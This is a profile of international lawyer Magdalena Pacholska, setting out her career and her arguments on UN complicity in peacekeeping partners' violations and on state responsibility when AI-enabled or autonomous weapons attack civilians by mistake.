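# Magdalena Pacholska: career and work on international responsibility and military AI

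## Who is Magdalena Pacholska, and how did the career lead to military AI?

Magdalena (Magda) Pacholska is an international lawyer who advised the Polish armed forces before she became a full-time researcher on military artificial intelligence (AI). She studies who is responsible under international law when an international organization, a state or a machine contributes to unlawful harm in war. Her best-known publications are a 2020 book on the United Nations' part in violations that others commit and a 2022 article on AI-enabled weapons that hit civilians by mistake.

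Her latest documented post is a post-doctoral fellowship at the University of Haifa, Israel, in the Minerva Center for the Rule of Law under Extreme Conditions, which studies law in wars, disasters and other emergencies. The Center listed her as a fellow in *Participants in workshop on: Multiple, Complex & Cascading Extreme Conditions*, its list for a meeting in Hamburg on 21 and 22 November 2025. It is uncertain whether she still holds the fellowship. The Center is winding up after 14 years, with its closing symposium set for 23 and 24 November 2026. An undated staff list still includes Pacholska as a fellow, but this is weak evidence because it also lists as current a colleague whom the Center had already called a former fellow in the Hamburg document.

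### From Warsaw to the General Command

Pacholska studied security and law side by side. The Asser Institute in The Hague, a later employer, gives the fullest dated account in *Dr Magdalena Pacholska joins the DILEMA Team as Marie Skłodowska-Curie Fellow* (2021). It lists an MA in national security in 2012, a first degree in law from the University of Warsaw in 2013, and an LL.M. (a one-year master's degree for lawyers) in international criminal law in 2014 from the University of Amsterdam, in a joint programme with Columbia Law School in New York. The Asser Institute calls the school that awarded the MA the "Warsaw Military Academy", while American University Washington College of Law, in *Magdalena Pacholska*, calls it the Polish National Defense University. Both names probably refer to the same institution.

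Between degrees, she spent time at two EU agencies and a UN court. American University describes this as work experience at "two EU home and justice agencies" and the International Criminal Tribunal for Rwanda, which tried leaders of the 1994 genocide. The Asser Institute calls these stays internships and names the agencies as Europol (police cooperation) and Frontex (external borders). It places the third internship at the Arusha branch of the UN Mechanism for International Criminal Tribunals, which took over the Rwanda tribunal's remaining work. It also lists internships at the Institute for National Security Studies in Tel Aviv and at the US Senate. None of the internships has a public date.

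Her early writing was about peacekeepers. In 2015 she published an article in the *Journal of International Criminal Justice* on how international criminal tribunals had dealt with attacks on peacekeepers. It won the journal's prize for that year, according to the publication list in the Asser Institute's *Dr Magda Pacholska LL.M*. Peacekeepers wear uniforms and often carry weapons, but the law generally protects them from attack as it does civilians, as long as they stay out of the fighting. In 2017 she wrote commentaries on several UN documents for an Oxford reference collection. The documents included the Security Council resolution that set up a Force Intervention Brigade and the UN's policy on checking the human rights record of outside forces before supporting them.

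Pacholska's doctoral research moved from crimes against peacekeepers to wrongs that peacekeepers contribute to. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem awarded her the doctorate in 2019 for *United Nations' Responsibility for Aiding and Assisting Human Rights and Humanitarian Law Violations*, a dissertation on peacekeeping supervised by Professors M. Hirsch and A. Zimmermann. She wrote it within "Human Rights under Pressure", a doctoral programme that the Hebrew University ran with the Free University of Berlin. According to *GRK 1879*, by the German research funder DFG, the programme began from legal questions and brought in political scientists, philosophers and historians. She was also a visiting scholar in Berlin and at a Max Planck institute in Luxembourg.

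For the two years before September 2021, Pacholska was a legal adviser at the Polish General Command of the Armed Forces. Her book on UN peace operations, *Complicity and the Law of International Organizations* (2020), came out while she was there. She worked on the legal side of interoperability, the ability of different forces to operate together. Those forces may be different services, such as an army and an air force, or come from different countries. Allies do not always have the same legal obligations. Poland, for example, has ratified Additional Protocol I of 1977, the main treaty on the conduct of attacks, and the United States has not. A legal adviser to an allied operation has to know what each partner may do, and what follows for the others if one of them breaks the law. The second problem is close to the one in her dissertation, but it concerns allied states instead of the UN.

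### The Asser Institute and I2 RAMP

Pacholska moved into military AI on 1 September 2021 by joining the Asser Institute. AcademicTransfer's *T.M.C. Asser Institute* describes it as a research centre for international and European law, and it works in association with the University of Amsterdam. The institute was already running a project on the subject, Designing International Law and Ethics into Military Artificial Intelligence (DILEMA), funded by the Dutch Research Council. According to the Asser Institute's *About the Project*, DILEMA began in September 2020 and was planned to last four years. A later listing, *Designing International Law and Ethics into Military AI (DILEMA)*, gives a later end date of 31 December 2024.

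DILEMA studied human agency, particularly the less visible ways in which software can weaken it. A decision-support system, for example, analyses data and recommends targets or actions to a human, who formally makes the decision. But a tired or hurried officer may approve whatever it recommends, in which case the software has in effect made the choice. The project's researchers aimed to establish why human control matters, at which stages of which military tasks people must keep it, and how engineers could build systems that stay within those limits.

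Pacholska brought her own project into this larger one, Implementing International Responsibility for AI in Military Practice (I2 RAMP). It ran from 1 September 2021 to 31 August 2024 on a Marie Skłodowska-Curie Individual Fellowship, an EU grant that pays researchers to move between countries or sectors. The EU covered the full cost of €263,358.72, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of EU-funded research.

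The Asser Institute's *Implementing International Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence in Military Practice (I2 RAMP)* sets out three research questions:

1. Which legal and ethical problems does AI raise in military use, and are they unusual enough to justify treating AI-based equipment differently from other advanced weapons?
2. Who can bear international responsibility for wrongs done with military AI, and by what legal routes can one hold individuals and states responsible?
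3. How can that responsibility be put into effect, and what practical guidelines would help states and commanders to prevent breaches or limit the harm afterwards?

If military AI is legally unlike anything before it, lawyers may need new rules before they can say who is responsible. Otherwise, the task is to apply the existing rules. Pacholska took the second view, and the project's final report, CORDIS's *Implementing International Responsibility for AI in Military Practice*, traces the main difficulties to weaknesses that the law of war already had.

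The funding proposal, in CORDIS's *International responsibility for AI in the military*, explains why a military lawyer would work with ethicists and computer scientists. AI was already in use on battlefields, in decision-support systems and in algorithms that predict risk, but there was no agreement on who should answer for violations, or on what principles. The EU had largely left the matter alone, and the European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI expressly excluded military uses. Pacholska could contribute knowledge of international law and experience advising a headquarters to the DILEMA team, which already had expertise in ethics and computer science. The combination makes practical sense because whether a commander took enough care with a machine's recommendation depends partly on how the machine works and on what its users could have known about its errors.

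The Asser Institute's *Project Team* lists Bérénice Boutin, an international lawyer, as the leader of a group that included a professor of military law, an ethicist, a computer scientist and a specialist in the computer modelling of legal knowledge. The University of Amsterdam lists a 2022 paper from this collaboration, by Tomasz Zurek, Taylor Woodcock, Pacholska and Tom van Engers, on modelling proportionality for decision-support systems. Proportionality is the rule that forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. The rule is hard to program because harm and advantage have no common unit. Pacholska also helped to organise the project's conference in The Hague in October 2023 and, according to the Asser Institute's *DILEMA 2023 Conference*, chaired a panel there on how military AI affects conflict.

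By the end of the fellowship, I2 RAMP had produced two book chapters and four journal articles, one of them still forthcoming. CORDIS also lists nine conferences, five workshops, two guest lectures and a newspaper interview. The original plan was to produce "viable operational guidance" as well as academic work. The publications in the final report are all chapters and articles, so commanders have to draw any guidance from the arguments in them.

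### Fellowships, a UN roundtable and a journal

Pacholska was also a research fellow at American University in Washington while she was a postdoctoral researcher at Asser. The International Society for Military Law and the Law of War, a professional association for military lawyers, places the fellowship in the university's Tech, Law & Security Program. The fellowship's dates are not public, but both the Society and the university describe her as holding the two positions at the same time, so at least part of it fell between September 2021 and August 2024.

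Her contacts with policymakers date from the end of that period. In February 2024 she took part in a China-Europe dialogue on AI and international security in Munich, according to the University of Amsterdam. Early that year she was also invited to join the Roundtable for AI, Security and Ethics (RAISE), which the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) leads in partnership with Microsoft. The project's own report to its funder, available on CORDIS, describes RAISE as a neutral platform, planned to last several years, where people from different regions and sectors can discuss AI in security and defence. The report presents the invitation as a way for the research to continue to have influence.

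Pacholska's Asser fellowship in The Hague ended on 31 August 2024, and by late January 2025 she was affiliated with the Minerva Center in Haifa. Her exact starting date there is not public. The Minerva Center's profile, which calls her a post-doctoral fellow, is undated, and the Asser profile, from about 2024, still describes the old fellowship in the present tense. Her research for an article on facial recognition in targeting, written with Minerva Center research fellow Ido Rosenzweig, carried over from The Hague to Haifa.

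Alongside these posts she has been managing editor of *The Military Law and the Law of War Review*, and the Minerva Center still listed her in that role in November 2025. In *The Review*, the International Society for Military Law and the Law of War describes its journal, which dates from 1962, as among the "oldest and most respected" in its field. The journal is peer-reviewed and takes articles in six languages on matters of interest to military lawyers. Pacholska may also be the Society's Director of Publications, but the Society's *Publications* gives that title to her and, a few paragraphs later, to Vaïos Koutroulis. One of the two entries is presumably out of date.

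### The law behind the arguments

All of this work is based on international humanitarian law (IHL), the law that governs conduct in armed conflict. IHL binds every side equally, regardless of who was right to go to war. Its main sources are the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, the Additional Protocols of 1977, and custom, which is practice that states follow because they accept it as law.

Two of its rules come up constantly in the debate on AI. The principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians as such. The duty to take precautions in attack requires those who plan and carry out an attack to do everything feasible, before and during it, to verify the target and spare civilians. The disputed systems include decision-support systems and autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Once activated, an AWS selects and engages targets without further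 human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of IHL, warns in its *Frequently asked questions* (2026) that new military technologies, including AI, often increase the risks to civilians.

International lawyers call distinction and precautions primary rules because they impose duties. A separate body of secondary rules determines who is responsible for a breach and what that party owes. Much of Pacholska's argument depends on this separation. Suppose that software labels a bus full of civilians as a troop carrier, a commander approves the strike, and the passengers die. Primary rules determine whether the strike breached the rule of distinction or the duty of precaution. Secondary rules determine whether the state must pay compensation, a question that arises only if there was a breach.

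The standard statement of the secondary rules for states is the articles on responsibility of states for internationally wrongful acts (ARSIWA), which the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001. They are not a treaty, but courts rely on them heavily. Under ARSIWA, a state is responsible when conduct breaches one of its international obligations and is attributable to it, meaning that the conduct counts as the state's own. Soldiers' conduct is usually easy to attribute because armed forces are organs of the state, and the conduct of state organs counts as the state's own even when they exceed their orders. A responsible state must stop the wrongful conduct if it is continuing and make reparation for the injury.

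To convict a commander of a war crime, a court generally has to find intent or knowledge, which a commander who honestly mistook the bus for a troop carrier will normally lack. State responsibility has no such general requirement; how much the state of mind of a state's agents matters depends on the primary rule in question. A commander's acquittal therefore does not settle whether the state is responsible. This matters for the feared responsibility gap, in which nobody can be held responsible for harm done by an autonomous system. People who see such a gap often have criminal trials in mind. The gap may be much narrower, or absent, once state responsibility is considered, but that depends on whether an honest mistake breaches IHL at all, and lawyers disagree about this.

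In 2011, the Commission adopted articles on the responsibility of international organizations (ARIO). They carry over much of the structure of ARSIWA, including responsibility for complicity, meaning aiding or assisting another actor's internationally wrongful act. These rules do not always fit international organizations well. The UN, for example, has no army. Its peacekeepers are soldiers lent by member states, and they often work beside the troops of a host government whose conduct the UN does not control.

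## When is an international organization responsible for violations it helps others commit?

UN peace operations often support the army of the country where they work. They transport its soldiers, help it set up bases and pass it intelligence. Some of these armies abuse civilians. In her doctoral research and the 2020 book that followed it, Pacholska examines when the UN is responsible for its part in such violations.

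The question became more pressing as peacekeeping missions changed. In the 2000s most peacekeepers went to countries that already had a peace agreement. Gilder (2024), in *The Responsibility of the United Nations During Stabilization Operations*, reports that by 2015 two-thirds were working amid continuing conflicts. The Security Council created "stabilization" missions in Mali, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. These missions in effect take the government's side by helping it regain control of its territory.

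### The complicity rule

Suppose a UN mission lends trucks to a battalion of the host army, and the battalion drives them to a village and kills civilians there. A lawyer who wants to hold the UN responsible can argue either that the killings count as the UN's own conduct, or that they are the state's conduct but the UN is responsible for having helped.

The killings are difficult to attribute to the UN. The soldiers would have to be UN organs or agents, or the UN would need effective control over them, meaning factual control over the specific conduct. Gilder thinks this is unlikely because host-state soldiers take orders from their own government. Disputes about effective control usually concern the peacekeepers themselves. After the Srebrenica genocide of 1995, for example, relatives of the victims sued the Netherlands over the conduct of its battalion in the UN force. The Netherlands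 argued that the conduct was attributable to the UN, and the lower courts considered who had effective control.

Effective control also matters for complicity, because the help must be the UN's own conduct. If the truck drivers were soldiers lent to the UN by a member state and were following their own government's orders, the UN can argue that the state gave the help.

Under Article 14 of ARIO, the rule on aid or assistance, the UN would be responsible for lending the trucks, and the state would still be responsible for the killings. The International Law Commission's commentary, in the United Nations yearbook for 2011, bases this kind of responsibility on a causal contribution to the wrongful act. The UN would not be complicit if the battalion never broke the law.

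The Commission does not define aid or assistance, but Gilder includes weapons, money, logistics and technical support. According to the commentary, the help should contribute "significantly" to the wrongful act, so a few litres of fuel would not be enough. In his examples, Gilder applies a stricter test than "significantly" requires, because the violation must have been impossible without the UN's help. Trucks that let the battalion arrive a day earlier, before the villagers could flee, might well be a significant contribution even if the soldiers could have walked.

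The organization must also know the circumstances of the wrongful act. Lawyers disagree most about this condition, because Article 14 mentions only knowledge while the commentary also calls for intent to facilitate the wrong. A UN commander may lend the trucks knowing that the battalion will kill villagers, but hoping only to defeat the rebels. If the law requires the commander to want the villagers killed, the UN is not responsible. Gilder, drawing on other scholars, would infer intent from the decision to help despite knowing, or being virtually certain, that the wrong will occur. Suspicion based on the army's past record would not be enough.

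Finally, the act must be one that would be unlawful if the organization itself committed it. An organization is therefore not responsible for helping a state break a rule that binds only the state. The parties to human rights treaties are mostly states, so the UN's responsibility for assisting human rights violations in its peace operations depends largely on whether customary human rights law binds it there. The Leuven Manual, a guide to the law of peace operations, concludes that it does.

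### What the book adds

Pacholska's *Complicity and the Law of International Organizations* builds on earlier scholarship about states that help other states break the law. Her publisher, Edward Elgar, calls it the first book to focus on how to establish that international organizations are complicit in violations of human rights law and international humanitarian law. According to the publisher's summary, she examines the mandates and working methods of UN peace operations, then reconsiders effective control and due diligence and applies them to the UN. A separate chapter covers cases where several actors are responsible at once.

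Due diligence is a duty to take reasonable steps against harm that someone else may cause. Breaching it is a wrong in itself, separate from complicity. The Commission makes the same distinction in its *Draft articles on the responsibility of international organizations, with commentaries* (2011): when an organization has a duty to prevent certain conduct by its members, the breach lies in its own failure to prevent it. A commander who avoids finding out about the battalion's record before lending it trucks may lack the knowledge that Article 14 requires, but may still have failed to exercise due diligence. This argument works only if the UN owes the local population such a duty, which Gilder regards as unsettled.

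The publisher advertises "workable normative solutions" but does not list them in its summary. It says they aim to balance the UN's duty not to contribute to violations against its need to carry out its mandate in a volatile environment. That aim rules out holding the UN responsible for every abuse by a partner, because missions could then hardly work with an army at war. It also rules out holding the UN responsible only when it wanted the abuse to happen, since that would almost never be the case.

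Much of the published praise for the book comes from people close to Pacholska. Moshe Hirsch and Andreas Zimmermann, who endorsed it, supervised her doctorate. Benjamin Nussberger's favourable review appeared in *The Military Law and the Law of War Review*, where she has been managing editor. Better evidence of the book's influence is that UN reports had already cited it, as Kobi Leins noted in a review for *ANZSIL Perspective*. Gilder also refers readers to it on the disputed question of knowledge and intent.

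### UN support to the Congolese army

The Commission illustrates Article 14 with a case from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. In 2009 the UN mission there, MONUC, had a mandate to support the national army, and an internal memorandum had warned that the army might violate IHL, human rights law and refugee law. On 12 October the UN's Legal Counsel advised the mission that if it had reason to believe army units in an operation were committing violations, it should raise the matter with the army and the government. If the violations went on, the mission "may not lawfully continue to support that operation", even with logistics, and had to withdraw from it completely.

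MONUC's logistical support was clearly assistance. Its significance would depend on the operation, since transporting soldiers into position contributes more to an attack than feeding them once they are there. As for whether the violations would also have been unlawful for the UN, the Legal Counsel relied on the UN's own obligations under customary law and the UN Charter, and so assumed that these areas of law apply to the UN as well as the Congo.

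Knowledge is harder to establish because "reason to believe" is a lower standard. The Legal Counsel also did not mention intent. Gilder infers that the UN treats reason to believe as equivalent to knowledge or virtual certainty. A simpler explanation is that the Legal Counsel derived the advice from the UN's duty to uphold and encourage respect for the law, which could oblige a mission to withdraw before it became complicit. The Commission did not say whether continued support would have made the UN responsible under Article 14. The case is therefore good evidence that the UN's lawyers accepted a legal limit on support, but it does not establish that the UN was complicit.

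The UN then turned the advice into a general policy. Tanaka (田中), in a Japanese study of UN responsibility for aiding states, traces the sequence from MONUC's support for an army operation, Kimia II, to a policy of conditional support and then to the Human Rights Due Diligence Policy. The Secretary-General issued the due diligence policy on 13 July 2011, according to *Conference Report HRDDP April 2014* (2014) by ZIF, a German centre for peace operations. He sent the text to the General Assembly and the Security Council with *Identical letters dated 25 February 2013 from the Secretary-General* (United Nations, 2013).

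The main rule in the United Nations' *Human Rights Due Diligence Policy on UN support to non-UN security forces* forbids support where there are substantial grounds for believing that the recipients present a real risk of grave violations. According to UNODC, the UN's drugs and crime office, the policy covers every UN body that supports national armies, police forces or regional peacekeepers. The UN Development Group's *Guidance note on human rights due diligence policy* (2015) sets out how UN staff should assess the risk of violations, reduce it and monitor the recipients.

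Under the policy, a real risk is enough to stop support, whereas Article 14 requires knowledge, so the policy should take effect earlier. But the policy's main rule, unlike Article 14, covers only grave violations. A mission can therefore comply with that rule and still, in principle, be complicit in a lesser wrong.

Mali shows why the policy is hard to rely on. The UN said that its help in planning the return of Malian forces to the north fully complied with the policy. It also acknowledged repeated allegations of violations during Mali's counter-terrorism operations, including executions, torture and enforced disappearances. Gilder calls the policy an "unspoken shield" because, when support continues, the UN implies that it does not know enough about the violations, or has not contributed enough to them, to be responsible. Outsiders cannot tell whether this is true without the underlying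 risk assessments.

### Objections

Some lawyers doubt that ARIO is a firm enough basis for such arguments. Mohay, Kis Kelemen and colleagues (2023), in *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*, find that its status is still disputed, and that parts of it may be customary law or only proposals for developing the law. Critics also complain that the Commission copied the rules for states with little practice to go on. The Commission admitted that practice was limited, but saw no reason for the rule to change when the helper is an organization rather than a state. The Congo advice supports this reply to some extent, because the Legal Counsel found that existing law limited UN support two years before the Commission adopted ARIO.

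A more practical worry is that a strict rule would discourage cooperation. A mission that fears responsibility may withdraw from an abusive army and lose whatever influence it had. Pacholska's answer is the balance her book aims for. The 2009 advice shows one form this could take, since MONUC had to protest before it withdrew. Withdrawal is plainly right in some cases. In 2014, for example, the Security Council ended UN assistance to the government of South Sudan after civil war broke out and government forces committed widespread violations.

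Enforcement is the weakest point of the complicity rule. The UN has immunity in national courts, and although its standard agreement with host states provides for claims commissions, Gilder reports that none was set up in the agreement's first twenty years. International tribunals generally lack jurisdiction over organizations. For now, victims can do little with the rule, and it is mainly useful to legal advisers deciding whether a mission may continue its support.

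### Peacekeepers as targets, and organizations as lawmakers

Pacholska's prize-winning 2015 article, whose title begins "(Il)legality of Killing Peacekeepers", concerns the opposite situation, in which peacekeepers are the victims. Killing peacekeepers is not always illegal, because they lose their protection if they join the fighting. Working closely with a host army can therefore endanger peacekeepers as well as raise questions of complicity. In Mali, according to Gilder, armed groups attacked UN forces in retaliation for the mission's partiality.

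Her 2019 article, "New Kids on the Block?", looks at organizations as creators of customary law. Lawyers traditionally look to states for both elements of custom, the practice and its acceptance as law. Pacholska returned to the subject in a 2023 blog post on customary IHL, whose title, as listed by the Asser Institute, describes this two-element approach as a "legal fiction". This matters for complicity because Article 14 applies only to acts that would also be unlawful if the organization committed them, and for the UN, whether they would be unlawful often depends on custom. If organizations help make custom, policies such as the due diligence policy may in time contribute to the law that binds them.

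### AI surveillance at NATO and Frontex

"Many Hands in the Black Box" applies the law of international organizations to AI. Pacholska wrote it at the Asser Institute, for Berkes, Collins and Deplano's *Reassessing the Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2024), which also contains Gilder's chapter. She examines the legal consequences when an organization buys and uses AI-enabled surveillance technology, with NATO and Frontex (the EU's border agency) as her cases.

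The title refers to two problems, which the Asser Institute (2023) explains in a summary of the chapter. AI systems can be so opaque that nobody can tell how they reached a result, and organizations divide the work of developing, buying and using a system among many people and offices. When the system contributes to harm, it may be impossible to find the person whose mistake caused it.

Pacholska proposes treating equipment that an organization owns as its "agent". ARIO makes an organization responsible for the conduct of its agents, so if its AI system contributes to a wrongful act, the organization can be responsible even if nobody can trace the error to a particular official. She argues that this would stop organizations from outsourcing their responsibilities while letting them benefit from AI.

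Treating a drone as an agent of an organization is a bold reading of ARIO. ARIO defines an agent as a person or entity that the organization has charged with one of its functions, which fits a contractor better than a drone. The UN has already criticised the Commission for using the term "agent" too broadly. In many cases the reading is also unnecessary, because the people operating the drone are agents and the drone is their tool. It would help most when no individual's conduct explains the harm. Even then, it would settle only attribution. A lawyer would still have to show that the organization had breached an obligation.

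Within NATO, responsibility for drones would follow ownership fairly clearly. CEPA's *An Urgent Matter of Drones* (2024) notes that NATO collectively owns and operates its Alliance Ground Surveillance system, while individual members have many drones of their own. On Pacholska's reading, NATO would be responsible for the shared system, and each member would be responsible for its own drones under the rules on state responsibility. If NATO passed images to a member that used them for an unlawful attack, Article 14 would apply.

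Hired equipment is a harder case. The Pulitzer Center, which supports journalism, describes a pilot project under a Frontex contract in which drones along Bulgaria's border with Turkey sent live video to a command centre and flagged movements to operators. Frontex may not have owned the drones, in which case a lawyer would have to treat the contractor as its agent. Critics also accuse Bulgaria of systematically violating the rights of asylum seekers. Whether Frontex was complicit in any particular violation would depend on what it knew and how much the video contributed. Frontex says the project had comprehensive safeguards for fundamental rights.

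Pacholska concluded that organizations were unlikely, in the near future, to use AI in ways that broke the IHL rules on attacks. She saw a more immediate risk to privacy and argued that surveillance drones should undergo a legal review that covers privacy. She based this argument on NATO's 2021 AI strategy, which sets out principles of responsible use, and on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which requires states to check whether new weapons are lawful. However, Article 36 covers weapons and methods of warfare, which may not include surveillance drones, and it can bind NATO itself only if it reflects customary law.

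Her prediction about attacks may not hold for long. The OECD's *NATO Plans AI-Assisted Drone Network to Bolster Eastern Flank Defense* (2026) describes a planned network of drones and sensors to detect and deter Russian attacks. Human operators would make the targeting decisions, but NATO's AI would assist with detection and help them choose targets.

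## Who is responsible when an AI-enabled weapon attacks civilians by mistake?

When an army's weapon kills civilians by mistake, the weapon and the soldiers belong to the same state, but nobody meant to attack civilians, which makes responsibility harder to establish. In *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022), Pacholska argues that the law of state responsibility can handle such cases, with or without AI. Where that law leaves victims with no claim, she attributes the gap to an old uncertainty in international humanitarian law about honest mistakes.

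In 2004, Andreas Matthias wrote of a "responsibility gap" for machines that learn. The lawyers who took up the idea mostly discussed prosecuting individuals and gave less attention to states. In a 2015 report on "killer robots", Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic simply asserted that responsibility would be fairly easy to assign to the state using the weapon. Pacholska set out to show how that responsibility would be assigned.

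### The villagers and the base

Her argument uses a hypothetical case. State Alpha is fighting Beta, an armed group under another state's control. An automated system defends Alpha's base near the front line. It identifies people as threats if they carry a weapon, come within a set perimeter and show signs of hostility, such as ignoring warnings or keeping off the roads. It excludes anyone in a friendly uniform.

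One evening Beta attacks a village a few kilometres away. Many villagers flee, carrying machetes in case Beta's fighters catch them, and cross the fields towards the base in the dark. The system flags them. The commander orders lights and audio warnings, but the villagers keep coming.

In Variant I, the commander asks human sentries to look, and authorises fire after they confirm that the group is hostile. In Variant II, a fully autonomous system opens fire without human confirmation. In both variants, the weapon fires directly at civilians taking no part in the fighting. If they had died in an attack on another target, the main question would have been proportionality.

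### An honest mistake

Pacholska finds no breach of IHL in Variant I. She assumes that the commander had no feasible way to check the target further, so the duty to take precautions is satisfied. The commander also honestly and reasonably believed that the group was attacking, and in her view an attack based on such a mistake does not violate the principle of distinction. Without a breach, Alpha is not responsible, and it makes no legal difference whether the false information came from software or from sentries. Pacholska sees this as the responsibility gap, which would exist even if the base had no AI.

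Her analysis depends heavily on her assumption about precautions. A commander who knew that Beta had just attacked a nearby village should perhaps have expected refugees. Additional Protocol I also requires attackers to treat people as civilians when in doubt. Pacholska accepts the narrower reading that the United Kingdom adopted when it ratified the Protocol. Under that reading, the presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, and it does not override the duty to protect the troops.

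Few lawyers had examined whether an honest mistake breaches the principle of distinction. In real cases the attacker has often also failed to take precautions, which makes the attack unlawful regardless. Some scholars had pointed out that states compensate victims of mistaken attacks without admitting legal responsibility, and inferred that such attacks are lawful. Pacholska rejects this argument because states also pay without admitting responsibility after obvious violations. Her example is the 2015 US air strike on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan.

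Her best authority is the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission, one of the few bodies to rule on state responsibility for violations of international humanitarian law. In 2005 it accepted that Eritrean shelling had damaged civilian property in Ethiopia, but it found no evidence that Eritrea intended to target civilians or had otherwise acted unlawfully. In 2017 the UK High Court, in a case about arms exports to Saudi Arabia, described the principle of distinction as a ban on "intentional attacks against civilians".

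Several governments hold a similar view. New Zealand's military manual treats an attack as lawful if the commander honestly believed that the place was a military target. The US manual requires good-faith judgments based on the information available, and Israel has called the commander's intent critical. Pacholska also cites the Rendulic rule, from a 1948 Nuremberg judgment, under which a court judges a commander's decision by how the facts appeared at the time.

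This support is thin, and Pacholska herself calls the backing in case law and state practice modest. The British case depended on the meaning of "serious" violations of IHL, and the Claims Commission had limited itself to serious violations, so neither the British court nor the Commission had to decide whether an honest mistake is a lesser breach. Shelling that damages civilian buildings also differs from aiming at people in the mistaken belief that they are fighters. New Zealand's manual addresses the point most directly, but it gives only one state's view.

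Other scholars read distinction as an objective rule, which an attacker can break without meaning to. Additional Protocol I requires wilfulness for the grave breach of attacking civilians, but the basic rule does not mention it. On this reading, Alpha violated IHL in Variant I even though its commander did nothing blameworthy. Marko Milanovic and Sangeeta Shah disagree, arguing that "directing" an attack at civilians already implies some intent. The word can have either meaning, since the commander directed fire at these people but not at them as civilians.

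### When the weapon fires by itself

Pacholska reaches the opposite conclusion in Variant II. Nobody took the feasible step of checking the target, so she finds a breach of both precautions and distinction. She attributes the breach to Alpha because the commander, whose wrongful act was using the system, is an organ of the state under Article 4 of ARSIWA. IHL places its duties on the people who plan or decide on an attack. They cannot meet those duties by activating a weapon if they cannot foresee that it will engage only lawful targets.

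Pacholska calls the weapon in Variant II a FAWS, to distinguish it from the AWS that armed forces already have. An AWS such as the Phalanx system on US warships compares sensor data, such as heat, shape or trajectory, with a library of human-defined patterns. It "selects" a target only in this limited sense. A FAWS would be able to change its own rules of operation beyond a predetermined framework, and nobody would be able to stop an engagement once it had begun. Pacholska included the FAWS because people feared it, although it did not exist when she was writing and many military experts considered it fantasy.

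But Variant II does not depend on such a weapon. Nothing in the scenario suggests that the system rewrote its own rules, and an ordinary AWS set to fire without confirmation would have shot the villagers for the same reasons. Pacholska's conclusion is therefore more useful than the label implies, because it applies to weapons that already exist.

### The weapon as a state agent

Pacholska is uneasy about making the commander the only link between the weapon and the state. A FAWS might pass its legal review and still malfunction when the commander uses it in conditions like those of the tests. If the state's responsibility depended on the commander's wrongdoing, the commander would then face disciplinary or even criminal charges over a machine that was too complex to understand, which she finds unfair.

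She proposes instead to treat the FAWS as an "agent" of the state that fields it, so that the weapon's conduct would count as the state's own. Article 4 mentions only organs, but the International Law Commission's commentary to ARSIWA often refers to "organs or agents". In a 1949 opinion about the UN, the International Court of Justice defined an agent broadly as any person through whom an organization acts. Pacholska sees no reason the idea could not extend to objects. She later made a similar proposal for equipment that international organizations own.

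She presents this as a proposal for what the law should become, because no state or court has ever used the rules in this way. The 1949 definition refers to persons, and according to the commentary an act of the state must involve some human action or omission. International law has special rules that make states liable for damage caused by their space objects, but no general rule on responsibility for objects. Under Pacholska's proposal, calling the weapon an "agent" would not make it a subject of international law or a moral agent, and nobody could hold the machine itself accountable.

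The proposal would matter most where the commander acted reasonably, because under the 2022 account the victims then have no claim against the state. But it would settle only attribution, as with the equipment of international organizations. If distinction forbids only intentional attacks, a lawyer trying to show a breach would have to say what the weapon intended, which makes no sense because a weapon has no mind. The proposal therefore works much better with the objective reading of distinction, which Pacholska did not adopt in 2022.

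### Duties before deployment

In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Boutin also concludes that there is no responsibility gap for states. But while Pacholska holds that state responsibility is not premised on causation, Boutin argues that attribution requires a causal link between a person's conduct and the breach. An operator who has no real influence over a weapon may not provide that link, so lawyers have to look to the people who planned the operation or acquired the system.

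In Variant II, this gives much the same basis for attribution, the decision to deploy. The two accounts could differ in Variant I. If the software works too fast or too obscurely for people to assess its recommendations, their approval may be superficial, and the decision to adopt the system would then be the stronger basis for attribution.

Boutin also considers treating a highly autonomous system as a state agent, under Article 8 of ARSIWA, which covers conduct that a state instructs, directs or controls. But Boutin thinks this would indirectly support the idea that machines have moral agency or legal personality, and would rather preserve the role of humans in the law. Pacholska's disclaimer rules out that inference as a matter of law, though people could still draw it.

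The most useful addition is Boutin's account of duties that apply before anyone uses a weapon. A state can breach these duties even if no harm follows:

- Under Article 1 common to the Geneva Conventions, states must ensure respect for IHL. Boutin takes this to include designing and training algorithms to comply with it.
- The legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires arguably extends to AI systems that are not weapons themselves, because they can be means or methods of warfare.
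- A state that buys a system has to seek information from the supplier and test the product. Wilful blindness is no excuse.
- If tests show that a system cannot comply, the state must stop developing it or give humans a larger part in its use.

Pacholska expressly left these duties aside in 2022, but they could narrow the gap she found. Suppose Alpha never tested whether its system could tell attackers from armed refugees. Alpha would then have breached its obligations months earlier, even if the commander's mistake that night was reasonable. Boutin also raises the possibility of strict liability, which would make a state pay even if it had been careful, but this would require new rules.

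### From honest mistakes to the reasonable commander

Pacholska changed her position on mistakes in *Neither Criminal Nor Civil* (2023), an article on Russia's responsibility for attacks in Ukraine. In it she confines the Rendulic rule to criminal trials, although she had used it in 2022 to support her view of state responsibility. She now starts from the presumption that a target is civilian. In her view, an attack on civilians, or on infrastructure that normally serves civilian purposes, does not conform to the principle of distinction, whatever the attackers intended or knew. But it is wrongful only if the state cannot show that a reasonable commander, with the information available at the time, would have classed the target as a military objective.

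The I2 RAMP final report on CORDIS repeats this standard almost word for word, so she had already reached it in 2023, a year before the project ended.

Alpha might still escape responsibility in Variant I, but it would have to make its case, presumably with sensor data and the sentries' reports. Pacholska had not put that burden on the state in 2022. The change is an improvement for victims because the army usually holds most of the evidence.

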